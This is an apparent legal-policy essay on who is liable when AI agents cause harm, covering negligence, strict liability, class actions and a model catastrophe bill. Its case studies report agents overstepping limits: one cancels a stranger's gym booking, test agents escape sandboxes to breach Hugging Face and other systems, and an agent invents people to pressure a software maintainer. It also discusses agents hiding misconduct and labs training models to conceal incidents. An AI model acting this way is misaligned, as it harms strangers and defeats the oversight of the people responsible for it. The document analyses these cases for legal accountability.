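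According to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*, Andrew asked an AI agent to book him a place in a popular class. The agent did so and found that it could make bookings months further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was also fourth on a waitlist, and he asked whether the agent could move him to the top. It answered that it had already cancelled the booking of the person in first place while testing the system, which had moved Andrew up to third. He told it to reverse the change, but it couldn't. The gym's booking software checked whether a user was entitled to make a booking or join a waitlist, but it let anyone cancel anyone else's booking. Andrew had the agent email the software's supplier about the flaw, but nobody appears to have told the person whose booking was cancelled.

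The Next Web puts the cancellation before Andrew's question about the waitlist, while Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* puts it after, and the order could matter in court. The security researcher Florian Roth pointed out that the gym offered no legitimate way to jump to the top of the list, so he thinks Andrew was asking for a rule to be broken. The story also rests largely on Andrew's own account. The security expert Bruce Schneier took it at face value, and in *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) he calls it a real case of something he used to present as a hypothetical. Some of his readers doubted it, one of them because of Andrew's job. The legal questions are much the same even if some of the details are wrong.

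### Four possible defendants

Nobody can sue software. In The Next Web's report, Hayden Delaney, a technology lawyer at the firm Thomsons, lists who might be liable instead: the user, the designer of the agent software, the developer of the model and the operator of the vulnerable system. Any of them could probably have prevented the incident.

Andrew could have told the agent to use only the options open to an ordinary customer and to do nothing irreversible without asking. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the government's cyber-security agency, advises people to give agents only low-risk tasks and to review what the agents do, particularly when it may affect others. A court could treat such advice as evidence of what a careful user does, though few users will have read it. The makers of OpenClaw could have made the program ask for approval before cancelling anything. The supplier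 of the booking software could have added the missing check, probably at little cost, since the software already had similar checks on bookings and waitlists. Anthropic could have trained Claude to respect such limits more reliably, though that is much harder.

For this one incident, the missing check looks like the cheapest precaution, so under the Hand formula the supplier would be the first candidate for liability. But agents visit a very large number of websites, many of which have flaws. Thousands of suppliers would each have to find and fix theirs, whereas one improvement to a widely used model would protect them all. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* reports that Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, thinks frontier labs are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, with a share for companies that host or deploy the model if their choices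 contributed to the harm. A court can find several defendants negligent and divide the loss among them.

Andrew might reply that the agent went beyond its instructions. If he had sent a human assistant who went truly rogue, he would generally not be liable for what the assistant did. The law firm Mallesons doubts that this defence would work for software. Its *Agentic AI* points out that AI agents are computer systems, not agents or employees in the legal sense, and advises organisations to assume they are liable for what their agents do. The firm knew of no Australian case on the point. Its advice is for businesses, and a court might expect less of a man booking a gym class.

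### What the stranger could recover

Suppose a place in the class was worth $25 and the stranger at the top of the waitlist had an 80% chance of getting one. Her expected loss was then $20. If she sued for negligence in the United States, she might well show that somebody was careless, but she would probably recover nothing from any of the four. She suffered no injury or property damage, and the economic-loss rule excludes most other losses. She might have a claim against the gym under her membership contract, which the gym would probably settle with a free class.

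Strict liability, as American courts now apply it, would not help her either. It covers physical harm from abnormally dangerous activities, and booking a gym class is not dangerous. A legislature could make developers liable for every loss their models cause, including purely financial losses. The stranger would then be entitled to her $20 without proving carelessness, but she would still have to learn that an AI system had taken her place and find out whose model it was.

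The EU's new product liability rules cover the destruction of data, but not the record the agent deleted, because they exclude data used for professional purposes and the gym was using its waitlist to run a business. They don't cover the missed class either, because it is not an injury. The rules do improve on the 1985 directive for people with small losses, because they drop its exclusion of property damage below 500 European currency units (about €500). They also prevent a manufacturer from reducing its liability because somebody else's act contributed to the damage. If the agent had caused damage that the new rules cover, the supplier of the booking software could not have used Claude's behaviour as a partial defence. The makers of OpenClaw might escape liability through the exemption for non-commercial open-source software.

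Criminal law does not fill the gap. IBTimes UK's *AI Assistant Hacked Gym Booking System, Deleted Stranger's Reservation* identifies three Australian computer offences that might apply, but all three require the accused to have known that the access or the change was unauthorised. Andrew apparently learned of the cancellation only afterwards. Nobody has reported any charges.

Now suppose a clinic uses the same booking software, and the agent removes a patient from the waitlist for a scan. She has the scan three months later, and by then her illness is harder to treat. The agent has done the same thing, but the law treats the result differently.

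| | Missed gym class | Delayed scan that worsens an illness |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Probably nothing | Full compensation, if she proves carelessness and that the delay did the harm |
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Nothing | Probably nothing, because making bookings is not such an activity |
| A statute making the developer strictly liable for every loss | $20 | Full compensation, if she traces the harm to the model |
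| EU product liability | Probably nothing | Full compensation, if she proves a defect and that it did the harm |

It seems reasonable that the gym-goer gets little or nothing, because courts are expensive and a missed class isn't worth the time. The main argument for deciding who is liable in such cases is that the decision affects later ones.

### Early rulings and later cases

Courts decide as a matter of law whether a developer owes a duty of care to strangers affected by its agents, and the answer does not depend on how much the stranger lost. In the United States, an appeals court's answer binds the courts below it, and courts elsewhere often follow it. The first suitable case to reach an appeals court, even one over a small loss, could therefore set the rule for later cases involving much greater harm.

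Cases with trivial facts have produced important rules before. In *Donoghue v Stevenson* (1932), a woman said she had fallen ill after finding a decomposed snail in a bottle of ginger beer a friend had bought for her. Although it was never established in the case whether there had been a snail, Britain's highest court held that a manufacturer owes a duty of care to consumers with whom it has no contract. That ruling became the basis of modern negligence law in Britain and Australia.

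Even a decision that sets no binding precedent can have some influence. In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$800 because a chatbot on its website had misinformed him about discounts for bereaved travellers. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that it was not responsible for what the chatbot told him. Mallesons relies partly on this decision when it tells Australian companies to assume they are liable.

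A small case may also be a better place to settle the law than a large one. After a disaster, a judge may be tempted to stretch the rule to compensate sympathetic victims, or to narrow it because full damages would ruin an important company. A judge deciding a C$800 claim has little temptation to do either.

But this mechanism works only if somebody sues and somebody appeals, and people with small losses rarely do either. A lab that expects to face the same question many times can also settle the cases it would probably lose and fight the ones it would probably win, so that the early precedents favour it. An individual plaintiff has no similar reason to care about the next case. To get good rules early, legislation or a test case brought by a public body may work better than waiting for someone like the gym-goer to sue.

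### Decisions that labs are making now

Labs are already deciding how their models should treat the limits other people set, what records their agents keep, and when an agent must ask for approval. A court may not judge these decisions for years. Until then, the legal incentive comes from how labs expect courts to rule.

Suppose a lab could build a control for $3m that would prevent $10m of expected harm to strangers. If the lab knows it would have to pay for the harm, it builds the control. But if the law is unclear, the lab may see only a 25% chance that a court would hold it liable. The control would then save the lab $2.5m in expected damages, which is less than it costs, so the lab doesn't build it. The harm happens, and if a court eventually finds the lab liable, the victims get their money, but the ruling comes too late to change the lab's decision.

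Even a rule that the lab is not liable could be better than no clear rule. Operators of booking systems would know that nobody else would pay for intrusions by agents, and could fix their software or buy insurance. When the law is unclear, each of the four possible defendants in the gym case can hope that one of the others will pay.

Timing matters most for decisions that a lab cannot reverse. For example, a developer cannot take back copies of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) after publishing them, and a company that kept no record of its agents' actions in 2026 will have none to produce at a trial in 2030.

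The example assumes that the lab cares only about its average costs. A more cautious company might react to unclear law by spending too much on precautions, or by withholding a useful product for fear of one enormous award. Early rules would help here too, because the company would know which precautions are enough. There is little direct evidence about how frontier labs respond to expected liability, and they have other reasons to be careful. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was deliberately slowing some of its research after its agents had broken into another company's systems, although no court had held it liable for anything they did. Its reputation and the prospect of regulation probably mattered at least as much as tort law.

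### The same failure with more at stake

Axios compares the gym booking with a series of intrusions by agents that labs were running themselves. Those agents also pursued a goal by entering or altering someone else's system without permission. The systems were more valuable, but the known losses were still modest.

The best-known intrusion took place in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could carry out cyber-attacks. The agents escaped the isolated test environment, reached the open internet and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Reports by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that about 700 agents took part. *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face*, from the American network ABC News, describes a lawsuit alleging that the agents stole login credentials, uploaded malicious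 files and accessed parts of the infrastructure that runs Hugging Face's service.

Hugging Face had the most obvious claim, but it worked with OpenAI to deal with the intrusion and is not part of the lawsuit. The plaintiff is Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit that sued in San Francisco on 29 September. According to Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident*, LASST alleges that OpenAI deliberately switched off safeguards for the test, then failed to supervise the agents closely, and that it broke California's anti-hacking law. OpenAI says the suit is without merit.

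LASST did not own any of the computers that the agents entered. It is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets a private plaintiff challenge a business practice that breaks some other law if the plaintiff lost money or property as a result. LASST says that it had to divert resources from its normal work to explain the incident to regulators and the public. California's supreme court accepted in 2023 that staff time can count as such a loss if the organisation did not spend it preparing the lawsuit. LASST may struggle to show that it diverted resources, because educating people about AI risks sounds like its normal work. Private plaintiffs cannot obtain damages under this law, so the group is asking for an order that would keep OpenAI's agents out of other people's systems and require changes to how the company develops them. Such an order could matter a good deal to OpenAI,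 even though it would not compensate anyone.

State officials have mostly been gathering evidence. In early August, 15 Republican attorneys general told OpenAI to keep its records of the intrusion (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). California opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena on 1 October. *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (California Department of Justice, 2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta as saying that developers have a legal responsibility to prevent cyber-attacks by their models even during testing. Delaware, whose justice department had approved OpenAI's conversion into a for-profit company a year earlier, has also served a subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). Florida was already suing OpenAI, and its request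 for an injunction relies partly on the intrusions (National Law Review, *OpenAI Sued for AI Agent Hacks*).

Days after OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered the systems of three organisations during tests. According to a commentary on Mondaq, an outside company helping with the tests had mistakenly left a supposedly isolated environment connected to the internet. The models were meant to attack simulated networks, but at least one treated the real systems as part of the simulation and got in through weak passwords and other basic flaws. Two of the organisations did not know about the intrusions until Anthropic told them months later. None of the three appears to have sued.

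In the third case, in June 2026, an OpenAI agent collecting public data on Australian health spending gained access to a government statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The agent reached private files of general data, though OpenAI says it found no evidence of access to patients' records. OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August and told the government on 10 September, in an email to a general inbox. The message took several more days to reach the national cyber-security centre. Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, promised an inquiry that would consider whether OpenAI could be prosecuted. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's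 chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary committee in October.

By November, OpenAI looked unlikely to face a penalty. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the agent had broken no current law and that the federal police had not opened an investigation, because nobody had formally reported a crime. Albanese called the intrusion minor, but his government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review, including mandatory safety standards, deadlines for reporting incidents and a new regulator that can impose large penalties. Another recommendation is a new criminal offence. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that it would apply when a model engages in harmful activity and the company that developed it failed to take reasonable measures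 to prevent the harm. In effect, this is a negligence standard with criminal penalties. The government plans to introduce an AI bill in parliament in 2027.

The Australian response is probably the clearest example so far of a low-stakes incident changing the law. The government did not need a large loss to act, because the intrusion had shown that existing law did not cover this kind of conduct. But it acted through legislation and a regulator rather than waiting for a court to rule on a claim for damages, and nobody brought one.

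The size of the loss in these incidents depended largely on what happened to be behind the flaw, whether a gym's waitlist or a government's statistics. This suggests that a model which often ignores small limits will sometimes ignore important ones. The intrusions at OpenAI and Anthropic could be blamed on faulty test environments, but the commentary on Mondaq also describes tests by Britain's AI Security Institute in which agents had internet access by design. The institute found 19 unauthorised actions across 122 sessions, in ten of its runs. In the most serious, an agent tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and invented people to put pressure on the human in charge.

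A court need not treat the gym booking as a catastrophe. Suppose that agents overstep their limits 1,000 times, and that 999 of these failures cost $20 each while one costs $5m. The total is about $5.02m, or $5,020 per failure. A lab that pays the full value of every loss already has the right incentive, and nearly all of that incentive comes from the one serious case. But the lab needs to know about the rule while the failures are still costing $20. If the lab couldn't pay for the serious case, damages in the small cases would have to provide more of the incentive, which is the usual argument for extra damages after near misses.

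### Small losses that add up

Some harms are small each time but happen very often. If a fault in a shopping agent costs a million people $50 each, the total loss is $50m. Hardly any of them will sue, since filing a claim costs at least $30 even in a California small-claims court, and preparing one takes hours. A lab that expects no lawsuits has no legal reason to spend even $1m on preventing the fault.

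In America, the main way to pursue many small claims is a class action, in which one or a few victims sue on behalf of everybody with the same complaint and the lawyers take their fee from whatever they recover for the group. Combining a million $50 claims into one $50m claim makes it possible to pay for an expert on machine learning. A federal court will allow a class action for damages only if there are too many victims to join the suit individually and the questions they share outweigh the ones that differ between them. Claims over one fault in one version of a model might meet this test, but claims over a million incidents with different agents, instructions and websites probably would not.

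Companies can often block class actions by contract. In a case the Supreme Court decided in 2011, customers complained that AT&T had charged them about $30 in sales tax on phones it had advertised as free. The court held that AT&T could enforce a contract term that required customers to take disputes individually to arbitration, a private alternative to the courts. Almost nobody goes to arbitration over $30. Such terms bind only the users who accept them, so the gym-goer could still join a class action against a lab with which she had no contract.

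Another obstacle is that federal courts hear only claims about concrete harm. In 2021 the Supreme Court considered a credit agency that had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and criminals. It held that only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages. The rest had an error in their file that had not yet hurt them. Many small failures by AI agents may look similar, such as when an agent reads a private file and does nothing with it.

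Attorneys general can act where individuals do not. They can sue in the name of the state without the victims' consent, and a company's contract with its users does not bind them. They can also demand documents before deciding whether to sue. In June 2026, 42 of them sent OpenAI a joint subpoena about how it treats its users, according to *OpenAI being investigated by coalition of 42 US state attorneys general* (Lyn, 2026). But they have limited staff and choose their cases, so they may not pursue a harm that is spread thinly over many people and never reaches the news. The money they win often goes to the state rather than to the victims, but this does not weaken the company's incentive, which depends on how much it pays.

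Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has brought several class actions against AI companies, told Axios that firms like his can act almost like "private attorneys general" while Congress is deadlocked. Such firms have a strong reason to look for cases that public officials miss. They also have a reason to settle quickly for a large fee, which is why a judge must approve class action settlements.

Class actions and public lawsuits don't work if nobody knows about the harm. The stranger at the gym has no idea why she lost her place, and two of the three organisations in Anthropic's case learned of the intrusions from Anthropic. According to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*, OpenAI and Anthropic told Australia's parliament that they would welcome a duty to report incidents caused by their agents, and conceded that reporting is currently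 voluntary. For small and scattered harms, such a duty may help more than any change in the liability rule.

### Reasons to wait

An early rule may lock in a mistaken view of the technology, because rules become hard to change once courts and companies have relied on them. Suppose a court in 2026 held that users are always responsible for their agents because they can watch what the agents do. That might be fair to Andrew, who was exchanging messages with his agent as it worked, but it would make much less sense for someone whose agents carry out thousands of tasks a day.

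A court's early interpretation of a law can last for decades. Section 230 protects online services from liability for what their users post, and in 1997 a federal appeals court held that it protected America Online even after a victim had told the company about false and damaging posts. Courts across the country followed that interpretation, and most still do, although online services now select and recommend content in ways the judges in 1997 are unlikely to have foreseen. Many lawyers think the interpretation was right, but it has also lasted partly because it came first.

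One reply is that the existing rules still apply while everyone waits, and for harms like the gym-goer's they leave the loss with the victim. That is also a choice about who pays, made without much thought about AI. Legislators can reduce the risk of a lasting mistake by giving a new rule an expiry date, and judges can do so by deciding no more than a case requires.

Others would leave the law to develop case by case. Negligence adapts well to new technology because the duty to take reasonable care stays the same while the precautions it requires change. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that norms about reasonable precautions in AI are still emerging, but that negligence law can push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. A detailed rule written now might require precautions that are useless in two years.

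This is a good argument against setting the required precautions early. It is a weaker argument against deciding early who owes a duty to whom and which losses count, because those questions depend less on the state of the technology. Courts also learn only from cases that reach a ruling. People rarely sue over small losses, and large claims often settle, as the suits against Character Technologies did. A legal system that relies on learning from cases therefore needs some way to get enough rulings.

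Small incidents may also be a poor guide to large ones. The worst harms people fear from frontier models include a criminal using one to make a biological weapon, which has little in common with a missing check in a gym's software. Even the intrusions differ from each other. A model that attacks a real company after mistaking it for part of an exercise has made a factual error. Cancelling a booking that the model has correctly identified as somebody else's is a different problem, and training that fixes one may not fix the other.

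An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers in 2005. An independent panel later found that BP had taken its falling rate of personal injuries as a sign that the refinery's processes were safe. Most of those injuries came from everyday accidents, and preventing them had done little to prevent an explosion. A lab that greatly reduced the nuisances its agents caused could likewise take this as a sign that the agents were safe from serious failures. The analogy supports early rules only for serious harms that share a cause with minor ones, such as damage by agents that exceed their permissions. A history of small claims would be of little use in dealing with biological weapons.

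A related worry is that liability for small incidents would lead labs to suppress only the failures that people can see. The gym booking became public because the agent told Andrew what it had done. If Anthropic had trained Claude to leave such details out of its messages, there would have been no complaint and no news story, but the stranger would still have lost her place. A lab that pays for each incident that is discovered can save money by preventing incidents or by making them harder to discover, and the second may be cheaper. The threat of lawsuits may also discourage labs from looking for failures in their own testing.

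Australia's planned rules address this partly by penalising companies that don't report incidents by a deadline, and companies that do report can expect some protection from penalties. Such a rule works only if a company that hides an incident has a real chance of being caught, so someone outside the lab would need access to records of what the agents did. Neither negligence nor strict liability provides that access until a victim has sued.

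## The case for strict liability

Under strict liability, a frontier lab would pay for the harm its models cause even if it had taken every reasonable precaution. Gabriel Weil, a professor at Touro Law and the guest on Filan's podcast *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), is the rule's most persistent advocate. In an announcement for one of his talks, Harvard College (2026) summarised his proposal as strict liability combined with compulsory insurance and with punitive damages for risks too large to insure. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), he rejects the view of van der Merwe and colleagues that tort law should mostly fill gaps until regulation arrives.

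Renee Henson of the University of Missouri argued in the *Temple Law Review* in 2024 that courts could treat AI as an abnormally dangerous activity. Anat Lior, a Drexel professor, thinks frontier labs are often best placed to bear the main responsibility, and has compared an AI system to an employee. An employer normally pays for wrongs that an employee commits at work, however carefully it hired and supervised the employee, and by this analogy the company behind an AI system would pay for the system's wrongs. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, has drafted a bill that would impose strict liability for catastrophes.

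### Harm that reasonable care does not prevent

Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* begins with two neighbours, one whose blasting hits somebody with rubble and one whose pet tiger bites off somebody's hand. Both must pay even if they took reasonable precautions, because they chose to run the risk and their victims had no say in it. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) compares frontier AI to blasting and to handling toxic chemicals, because a high degree of risk remains even with safeguards. In the earlier example, a lab that ran a $2m test still left strangers with $1m of expected harm, which strict liability would move to the lab. Factkeepers' *The Legal Standard of "Strict Liability" Could Help Rein in AI* (2026), republished from The Conversation, describes the effect as shifting risk from society to companies that seek vast revenues.

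This argument, like Shavell's about activity levels, is strongest for people who don't use the product. Users can at least switch to a competitor, as Weil (2025) points out in *The Case for AI Liability*, but someone whose identity is stolen by another person's agent can't, because they aren't a customer.

Weil also thinks that liability works better than regulation when people disagree about how dangerous AI is. Legislators who write rules in advance have to decide how much precaution is worth its cost, and experts disagree widely about the size of the risk. Under strict liability, nobody has to settle that question first, because what a lab pays depends on how much harm its models turn out to cause.

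A lab must choose its precautions before anyone knows whether they are worth their cost. If it believes that a $3m control would prevent only $1m of expected harm, strict liability will not lead it to build the control, even if the true figure is $10m. Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer that expected more harm would charge more for cover.

### Choosing what to build

In negligence cases, courts rarely ask whether a driver's trip was worth the risk. Weil adds that they don't ask whether an SUV driver should have chosen a lighter car. He expects courts to be similarly narrow in AI cases, asking whether a lab used well-established safety practices but not whether it was reasonable to build a system with the features it has, given how little anyone knows about controlling it.

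The liability rule affects a model's design as well as its release. Suppose an agent asks its user for approval before changing anybody else's data. Customers find the step annoying, and removing it would earn the lab $4m more but add $6m of expected harm to strangers. Under negligence, the lab would remove the step if courts accept the agent's basic design as given. Under strict liability, removing it would cost the lab $2m overall, so the lab would keep the step.

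Ramakrishnan thinks courts can find a breach in the decision to go ahead at all, so he might argue that a negligence court would also require the approval step. He may well be right, since the step is easy to describe to a jury and other agents already have one. Weil's prediction seems more plausible for larger decisions, such as whether to train a model whose abilities nobody can forecast. To find a breach there, a court would have to hold that the lab should not have been in its line of business.

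### Precautions that nobody has invented

To prove negligence, a plaintiff must usually identify a precaution that the defendant should have taken. Following industry practice is not always a sufficient defense. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held the owners of two tugs liable for sending them to sea without working radios, although tug owners did not generally carry them. But radios were already on sale. If the precaution that would have prevented an accident does not yet exist, the plaintiff cannot argue that the defendant should have taken it.

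Much of the safety of frontier models may depend on precautions that have yet to be invented. Suppose that $1m of research has a 30% chance of producing a control that costs $1m to install and prevents $5m of expected harm. If the research succeeds, the control saves $4m, so the research is worth 30% of $4m, or $1.2m, which is more than it costs. A strictly liable lab will fund it. Under negligence, a lab owes nothing for the harm while the control doesn't exist, because no court could expect the lab to install it. If the lab funded the research, it would spend $1m and risk having to pay for the control as well.

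The best argument for strict liability seems to be that even a perfectly informed negligence court would struggle to hold a lab liable for skipping safety research that might not have worked. The court could in principle treat the failure to do the research as the breach, but the plaintiff would then have to show that the research would more likely than not have prevented her injury. She could not show this if the research had a 30% chance of success. The precautions Weil has in mind include changes to a system's architecture, research into alignment (making models do what people intend) and interpretability (working out what happens inside them), and more testing before a lab uses a model widely among its own staff. He adds that strict liability continues to give a company reason to improve a product after release, whereas an approval system gives it little reason to do so once a regulator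 has approved the product.

### Evidence inside the lab

The Future of Life Institute says that "victims can't prove what they can't see". A lab's own files hold most of the records of its choices about training and safeguards, and most of the people who understand those choices work there. American plaintiffs can demand documents once a suit is under way, but they need some idea of what to ask for and money for experts to read what they get. Strict liability makes most of this work unnecessary because plaintiffs don't have to prove that the lab was careless.

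In some cases, an AI system may cause harm without anyone having been negligent. Weil imagines a user who tells an agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send deceptive emails and steal people's identities, and it hides this so well that a careful user would not notice. The victims could sue the developer, but they would need to name a precaution that would have stopped the agent, and there may not have been one. A human who did the same thing would be liable to the victims, but when an AI system does it, possibly nobody is.

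Lior suggests that the problem of proof is not always so serious. She told Axios that "courts need not always pierce the black box to assign liability". If a self-driving car runs a red light, a court may infer fault from that fact without seeing the underlying data. This inference works only if careful companies normally avoid such accidents. If even the most careful lab cannot stop its models from occasionally doing something harmful, a harmful act is weak evidence that the lab was careless. Advocates of strict liability believe this is true of frontier models, so they have reason to doubt that inference will help most victims.

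Under strict liability, a plaintiff must still prove that the model caused the loss, and the records needed to prove it may also belong to the lab. In the Institute's example of a catastrophe, where a model helps somebody develop a biological weapon, causation could be harder to prove than carelessness.

### The six factors

A court could apply strict liability to a frontier lab under existing law by holding that the lab was carrying on an abnormally dangerous activity. Many states still decide what qualifies using section 520 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, the American Law Institute's summary of tort law. That section, published in 1977, lists six factors for a judge to weigh. No single factor is normally enough, and an activity can qualify without satisfying all of them.

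The first two are whether there is a high degree of risk of some harm to people or property, and whether the harm is likely to be great. A frontier lab could reply that the probability of a catastrophe is unknown and may be tiny. The official commentary partly answers this by saying that a comparatively slight chance can be enough when the possible harm is as great as that of a nuclear explosion. A judge would still need evidence that the danger was real. The incidents of 2026 show that agents can break into other people's computers, but not that they could kill anyone.

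Advocates of strict liability rely most on the third factor, whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk. This factor makes it awkward for plaintiffs to argue both negligence and strict liability from the same incident. If LASST's allegations about the Hugging Face intrusion are right, ordinary care might have prevented it, which supports a negligence claim but is poor evidence that the activity is dangerous even when done carefully. Intrusions that agents carried out despite proper containment by their developer would be better evidence for strict liability.

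The fourth factor, the extent to which the activity is not a matter of common usage, is disputed, so it is discussed separately below. The fifth, whether the activity is inappropriate to the place where it happens, comes from cases about explosives stored near houses. It hardly applies to software that people can use anywhere, though a court might think that a test of cyber-attacks was in the wrong place if the computer running it could reach the open internet.

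The last factor compares the activity's value to the community with its dangers. It would probably favor frontier labs. They could point to people who use their models for work, study and medical research, and few judges would want to rule that these uses are worth less than a risk experts cannot agree on. A plaintiff might have more success by defining the activity narrowly, for example as training models to carry out cyber-attacks, or releasing a model that its developer's own tests had shown to be dangerous.

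Even a lab that lost on all six factors would be strictly liable only for the kind of harm that makes its activity abnormally dangerous. In the standard illustration, a company that sends dynamite by truck is strictly liable if the dynamite explodes, but not if the truck runs somebody over. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) proposes a similar limit, under which labs would be strictly liable at least for harm arising from the inherent danger of systems with unpredictable capabilities and uncontrollable behaviour. If a court adopted strict liability because of the risk of biological weapons, the rule might therefore not cover a family whose son died after talking to a chatbot.

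### Whether frontier AI is in common usage

The Restatement (Third), published in 2010, turned the absence of common usage from one of six factors into a requirement. Under its test, an activity is abnormally dangerous only if it is not in common usage and creates a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. A judge who follows the newer text cannot find an activity in common usage abnormally dangerous, however great the danger.

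Whether the condition excludes frontier AI depends on whether the activity is training models or providing them to users. Only a handful of companies train the most capable models. Under the 1977 commentary, blasting and the manufacture of high explosives are not in common usage because few people do them, even though builders regularly need blasting done. On that reasoning, training a frontier model is uncommon. But under the 2010 commentary, supplying gas or electricity to most buildings in a town is common even if only one company does it, because the pipes and wires reach nearly every home. Providing a chatbot to hundreds of millions of users looks much more like supplying gas to a town than like making explosives.

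The usual justification for the condition is that people who take part in the same activity expose each other to similar risks and all benefit from it, as drivers do. This justification is weaker for AI, because someone who asks a chatbot for recipes doesn't expose the lab or her neighbours to anything like the risk that a frontier model might create.

Shavell, whose distinction between care and activity level supports much of the case for strict liability, wants to abolish the requirement that an activity be uncommon. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018), he accepts that courts should reserve strict liability for dangerous activities but sees no reason to consider how common they are. Hunting, construction and natural gas transmission are common and dangerous, and he thinks negligence liability does too little to control the harm they cause. If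 anything, a common activity does more total harm than a rare one. He also found that the drafters of the first Restatement appear to have invented the requirement in the 1930s.

This is a convincing criticism of the rule as policy, but it would help a plaintiff less in a trial court, where the judge must apply existing law. A state's highest court could drop the condition, and a legislature could do so more easily.

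### Makers and users of dangerous things

Courts usually apply the rule to people who use dangerous things and seldom to those who make them. A contractor who blasts rock is strictly liable, but the company that sold him non-defective dynamite normally is not. When John Hinckley shot President Reagan in 1981, he also wounded a police officer, who sued the gun's manufacturer. The District of Columbia's highest court held in 1989 that selling handguns was not an abnormally dangerous activity, because the danger came from what buyers did with them.

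In a leading case on chemicals, a federal appeals court refused in 1990 to hold American Cyanamid strictly liable for a leak of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid that the company had made and shipped. The chemical had leaked from a railway tank car in a rail yard near Chicago in 1979, and the yard's operator sued over the clean-up, which cost almost $1m. Judge Richard Posner wrote that the leak happened because somebody failed to maintain or inspect the car properly, so negligence law was adequate to deal with it. He also reasoned that a manufacturer does not carry on an abnormally dangerous activity merely because its product becomes dangerous when others handle it.

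One reply is that many frontier labs use the models they make. When somebody types a question into ChatGPT, the model runs on computers that OpenAI controls, and OpenAI can change the model, watch for misuse or cut the user off. A company that sells dynamite can do none of this after the sale. A lab is even more like a contractor using dynamite when it runs a model for its own purposes, as OpenAI was doing when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The comparison is weakest for a lab that publishes a model's weights and leaves other people to run it.

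Existing doctrine fits a lab's own training and testing best, a hosted service less well, and published weights worst. That order has little to do with danger, since the fit is worst for published weights, over which the lab has lost all control. A legislature that wanted strict liability for AI would have good reason to write a new rule instead of extending the existing doctrine.

Ryan Calo, a University of Washington professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they regard AI as socially useful. Courts deciding whether an activity is abnormally dangerous consider its value to the community and whether it is in common usage, and both considerations support his forecast. A disaster could change that forecast, but by then the companies would already have made the decisions that liability is meant to influence.

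### A model bill for catastrophes

Tsalidis's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), which the Future of Life Institute published in July, is a draft bill that any state legislature could adopt. It declares that developing, training and releasing a frontier model is an abnormally dangerous activity, which would remove the need to argue about the six factors. The lab would be strictly liable for all "catastrophic harm" that the model caused.

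The bill covers companies that develop, maintain or control a frontier model and have conducted or directed a training run of more than 10^26 floating-point operations (a measure of computation). The bill puts this figure in square brackets so that each state can choose its own. A frontier model is one that can perform tasks in at least two areas of human thought and can cause a catastrophe. The last requirement is easy to apply after a catastrophe, but beforehand a lab might sincerely believe that its model does not meet it. The bill exempts cloud providers, universities, users and businesses that deploy a model, though they remain liable under other laws.

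Harm counts as catastrophic if it includes any of the following:

| Type of harm | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Deaths | 100 or more |
| Substantial injury or illness | 500 or more people |
| Damage to property | More than $1bn |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure | "Significant", with no figure |

The bill counts deaths and injuries from a single event or from all of one developer's models over 12 months, and it also totals property damage over 12 months. This makes it broader than its title suggests. If a developer's chatbots caused 100 separate suicides in a year, the bill would appear to apply to all of them. If they caused 99, it would apply to none, and a family might wait months to learn whether the bill covered its case.

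The bill does not allow a lab to defend itself by showing that it took reasonable care or followed industry practice. The lab also may not argue that the model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. This goes further than California's law, which bars defendants from blaming a model's autonomy. The remaining defences mostly concern causation. The lab can argue that its model did not cause the harm, that its own contribution was too remote, or that the harm fell below the thresholds. It can also argue that the victim sued more than six years after she discovered, or should have discovered, her injury.

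If several frontier labs contributed to a model, a victim can recover full damages from any one of them, and that lab can then claim a share from the others. For published weights, the bill limits liability to reasonably foreseeable catastrophes within five years of release. The section on other models mentions neither limit, so a lab may face narrower liability if it publishes its weights than if it keeps them private. This is odd, because a lab can withdraw a hosted model but not a published one.

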